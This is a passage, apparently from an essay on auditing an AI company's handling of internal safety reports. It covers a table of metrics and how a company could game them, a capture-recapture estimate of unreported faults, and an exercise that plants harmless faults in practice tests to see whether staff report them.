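| Share of reports that investigators substantiate | Discourage weak reports or close difficult ones as "insufficient information" | The outcome of every report, including those without a finding |
| Launches that a warning delayed or changed | Announce an early date, then "delay" to the real one | The launch plan as it stood before the warning |
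| Pay, promotion and departures of reporters compared with similar colleagues | Exclude reporters from good projects without changing their pay | Interviews with former employees, free of any confidentiality agreement |
| Share of staff who say they would report a danger | Survey only loyal teams or make people fear that their answers aren't anonymous | An outside survey with response rates for each department |

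Some of these requests create risks. If only three people in a department reported anything last year, a table of their promotions would identify them. An auditor could examine the individual records in confidence and publish only totals covering several years.

An auditor can also estimate how many faults staff fail to report. The company first hands over its log of warnings, so that nobody can add to it later. The auditor then reruns a random selection of tests and checks which of the faults were already in the log. If the auditor finds 10 serious faults and staff had reported 4 of them, staff are reporting about 40 percent of faults. If the log contains 20 confirmed faults, the company probably has about 50, of which 30 are unreported. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

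With only 10 faults, the estimate is rough. It will also be too low if the auditor tends to find obvious faults, because staff are more likely to have reported those already. A company could make itself look better by steering the auditor towards tests its staff had already examined closely, so the auditor should choose the tests.

A more direct check is to plant faults. With the board's permission, an auditor could add 10 harmless faults to practice copies of tests, such as a grader that marks cut-off answers as failures. If staff notice 8, report 6 and get a decision on 2, the company's main problem is how it handles reports. If they notice 8 and report 1, staff may be afraid to speak up or may think reporting is pointless. A company could defeat this check by warning the teams, so only the auditor and one director should know where the faults are. They should tell staff about the exercise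 afterwards and keep planted faults out of any test that a real launch depends on.
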